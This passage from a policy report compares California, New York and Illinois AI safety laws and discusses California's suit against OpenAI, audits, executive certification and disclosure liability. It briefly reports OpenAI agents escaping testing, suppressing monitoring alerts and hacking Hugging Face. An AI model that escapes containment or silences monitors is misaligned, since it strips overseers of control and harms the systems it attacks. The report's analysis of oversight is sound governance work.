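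Illinois followed in July 2026. It was the third state to impose such duties and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final enactment. The table shows where the three states differ.

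| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules in the same law | Yes | No section on them | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
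| Required signature | None | None | Lead auditor |

None of these penalties is large for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 17½ hours. Executives probably care more about the threat of a public lawsuit that gives access to internal records.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The clearest test of enforcement so far began on 16 November 2026, when Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still form part of the case, because the unfair-competition law covers illegal business practices as well as fraudulent ones.

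Most of the dispute is about security, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". But the state also alleges that OpenAI publicly promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If that is true, the assurance was inaccurate, and it also lacked candour if OpenAI's staff knew it was wrong.

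CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. No court has tested the suit's allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

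Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The court order would affect OpenAI much more than the penalties, which would total $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, though the state may count violations in another way.

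In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Either way, an attorney general needs staff who can tell whether a set of test logs is complete. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

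### Audits by outsiders

Under the Illinois bill, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the section on frameworks, reports, false statements and redactions, so an auditor can look for problems before anyone sues. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

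Because the section includes the ban on misleading statements, an auditor could compare a system card with the original test results, rather than only check that certain files exist. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the senior staff responsible for them enough power. A competent auditor should notice if executives released a model without the review their framework required. After the audit, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

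The audit still measures a company largely against its own framework. A developer that promised review by "appropriate" bodies, as Google DeepMind did in 2025, could hardly fail unless it did no review at all, while one that promised review by a named panel before every release could fail more easily. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

An annual audit is also too slow to prevent a bad release. Developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to a figure cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a company would release about three models between audits, and customers might have replaced the first before learning that its system card was misleading. The audit would mainly deter the company from publishing another misleading card.

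The arrangement also resembles the old system in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their pollution auditors. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Illinois could have required random assignment and payment from a central fund, as the Gujarat researchers did.

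Brundage and colleagues propose other protections, including standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a developer and an audit firm. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Companies would have a structured process for correcting factual errors but could not influence conclusions. An auditor might send the company only the factual passages and log every change the company requests. This would improve on the approval rights OpenAI had over some of METR's posts.

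They also distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, so they can check every result in a folder it prepared without learning that an evaluator's most alarming test is missing. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the techniques to do that.

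Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could object before a launch, and could also encourage candour if they may read the first draft as well as the final one. But an evaluator who spends months with a team and needs its cooperation every day may start to share its view of which findings matter. A good contract would let the evaluator publish a complaint about missing access without the company's approval, and would prevent the company from ending the placement for doing so.

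Technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, which provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the committee provision adds little there unless the auditor reports to the committee directly rather than through the chief executive. The directors could then learn when leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

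### Procedures inside the company

Internal audit does a similar job with the company's own staff. The auditors check whether the company's controls work and report to the board, not to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues write that this is standard in listed companies, but that there is little evidence that AI developers extend such checks to their governance as a whole.

They divide possible audits into three levels, covering the model evaluations themselves, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, and the governance of decisions, including release approvals and the power to override them. They judge governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive. Audits of evaluations reveal the most about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date fastest.

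A governance audit is the natural remedy for a bypassed review. The auditor could check whether each release of the past year had a recommendation dated before its launch. With three or four major releases a year, there would be few enough to check them all. If OpenAI had had such an auditor during the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, the board might not have had to rely on one executive's screenshots and another's memo.

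According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the checking and how. The Code's safety and security chapter also provides for model reports, which go to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. This gives lawyers less reason to cut a sensitive result from the full report, but readers depend on the regulator to notice if the summary leaves out something important.

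The case for internal audit in AI companies rests mainly on experience in other industries. Gomez and colleagues compare designs but don't test any. They acknowledge that staff auditors may look less independent than outsiders, and that outsiders increase the risk of leaks. They describe a compromise in which a chief auditor on the staff brings in specialists and controls who sees what. This would work less well at a company whose founders control the board, because the auditor's reports would go to the people whose decisions they examine.

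Recording dissent is one of several smaller changes a company could make without creating a new department. Each member of a safety panel would mark "agree", "disagree" or "not enough evidence", with a sentence of explanation, and the sheet would go to the decision-maker and the board. Everyone has to mark something, so disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing. Lawyers may object that plaintiffs could obtain the sheets, and members might then write bland explanations. Even so, a count of the votes would be useful to the board.

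The company could also let evaluators attach a note of up to 100 words to their findings, which nobody else may edit. This would be a better remedy for softened wording than letting evaluators veto the final text, because a veto would let a mistaken evaluator hold up a launch. Any member of the team should be able to write the note, not just the safety lead, who most needs the executives' goodwill.

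Public change logs record edits made after publication. xAI and Anthropic have published them for some documents, so the practice is feasible. The main objection is that logging every minor edit would hide the important ones. To avoid this, a company could list only changes to results, conclusions, thresholds and commitments, and keep the old version online so readers can check for other changes.

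The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before there was any release to sign off. A rule could require the company to approve a safety case before training or internal testing continued. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model with strong hacking skills, the argument might be that the test machines had no route to the internet, that live monitoring would detect an escape, and that staff could stop every agent within minutes. The safety case should also list what would prove it wrong, such as a single agent contacting an outside server. If that happened, the company would have to pause, whatever the launch schedule.

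The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 partly follow this approach. But people who want to continue a project can write a persuasive safety case, and reviewers may miss its flaws, as they did with Anthropic's argument about automated research. Someone outside the project should therefore have the job of arguing against the safety case, and the decision-maker should read both arguments.

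### Personal certification by executives

None of the three state laws requires an executive to sign the safety report. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

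The executives also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Without these certifications, executives would have a reason to stay uninformed, because they would be vouching only for what they know. Someone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

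Research on how executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed financial reporting is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated profits less through accounting judgements and more through real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending to reach a target. The act changed many things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices reacted little when large companies' executives first certified their accounts in 2002, possibly because investors already knew which accounts to trust.

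For a system card, the two signatories could be the chief executive and the head of evaluations. They would certify that the card describes the released model, that it omits no result they know to be important, and that they have given the board every written objection from the evaluators. The last statement is probably the most useful because it is easy to check. An investigator who found an objection that never reached the board could show that the certification was false without having to settle whether the model was deceptive.

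Certification would not carry over perfectly from financial reporting to AI evaluations. Accountants have detailed standards for recording a sale, and an outside auditor checks the figures, but evaluators can still reasonably disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. An honest executive might therefore sign only cautious generalities. Certification could also cause a shift like the one Cohen and colleagues found. An executive afraid to certify a false result could approve easier or fewer tests and then sign an accurate model card. An auditor would therefore need to examine the list of planned tests as well as the results.

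### Whether liability makes documents less candid

Penalties for false statements might make a system card more accurate but less candid, because a company could avoid them by leaving information out. The state laws only partly allow this, since they ban misleading statements as well as false ones. A developer that reported a reassuring trial but omitted an alarming one on the same question could mislead readers even if everything it reported was true. But a developer that said nothing about a subject outside the required summaries would probably not be penalized.

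The second premise is that every optional sentence adds some legal risk. Let e be the chance that a sentence leads to a successful claim, L the cost of that claim, and b the benefit to the company of publishing it. A lawyer who considers only the company's interests will cut the sentence when

e × L > b

If e is one in 1,000 and L is $1 million, the expected cost is $1,000. That is trivial for a large developer, but b may be zero or negative for an embarrassing finding, so even a small cost is a reason to cut the finding.

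California's lawsuit offers some support for this premise, because Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against the company. The Associated Press reports that he cited OpenAI's statement that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer could decide against publishing such things. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" had hidden the extent of the problem, so the same lawyer also has reason to worry about withholding them.

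The argument also depends on lawyers having the final say, which they often do not, since evaluators want credit for their work and some executives want a reputation for openness. OpenAI published the jailbreaks that testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex even though SB 53 was already in force. Penalties may therefore make some documents less detailed, but not all. No study appears to have measured their effect on system cards.

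A law can limit omissions by specifying minimum content, such as the result of every planned test, the number of trials, the version tested, and any serious failure still unresolved at launch. Leaving out a required result would then be a violation in itself. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is $1 million, the omission has an expected cost of $50,000, compared with $1,000 for publishing the result, so a lawyer trying to minimize expected costs would keep it in.

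Companies may challenge such a list in court. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, on the disclosure of training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Test results reveal less about how a company built its model than its training data would, and a law could allow marked redactions for real secrets. A harder problem is that companies may report only what the list requires. Legislators can't list dangers that nobody has discovered yet, so if an evaluator finds a new one, the company could legally leave it out.

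Protected channels help with findings of this kind. An evaluator who may report to the attorney general, or an auditor who may read the unredacted results, can pass on a warning without putting it in a document that plaintiffs will read. California and Illinois exempt such employee reports from their public-records laws. The public learns less this way than it would from a candid model card, but the warning reaches someone who can act on it.

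The good-faith exemption may also help, although it entered SB 53 as a concession to developers. If evaluators honestly report a worrying result that later proves wrong, the company has not broken the law so long as the report was reasonable. Without the exemption, a careful lawyer would have much more reason to withhold early or uncertain findings, including those that readers most need before they start using a model. The exemption does not stop people from suing under other laws, so legislators who want more candour might extend similar protection to those claims, while leaving companies fully liable for harm their models cause.
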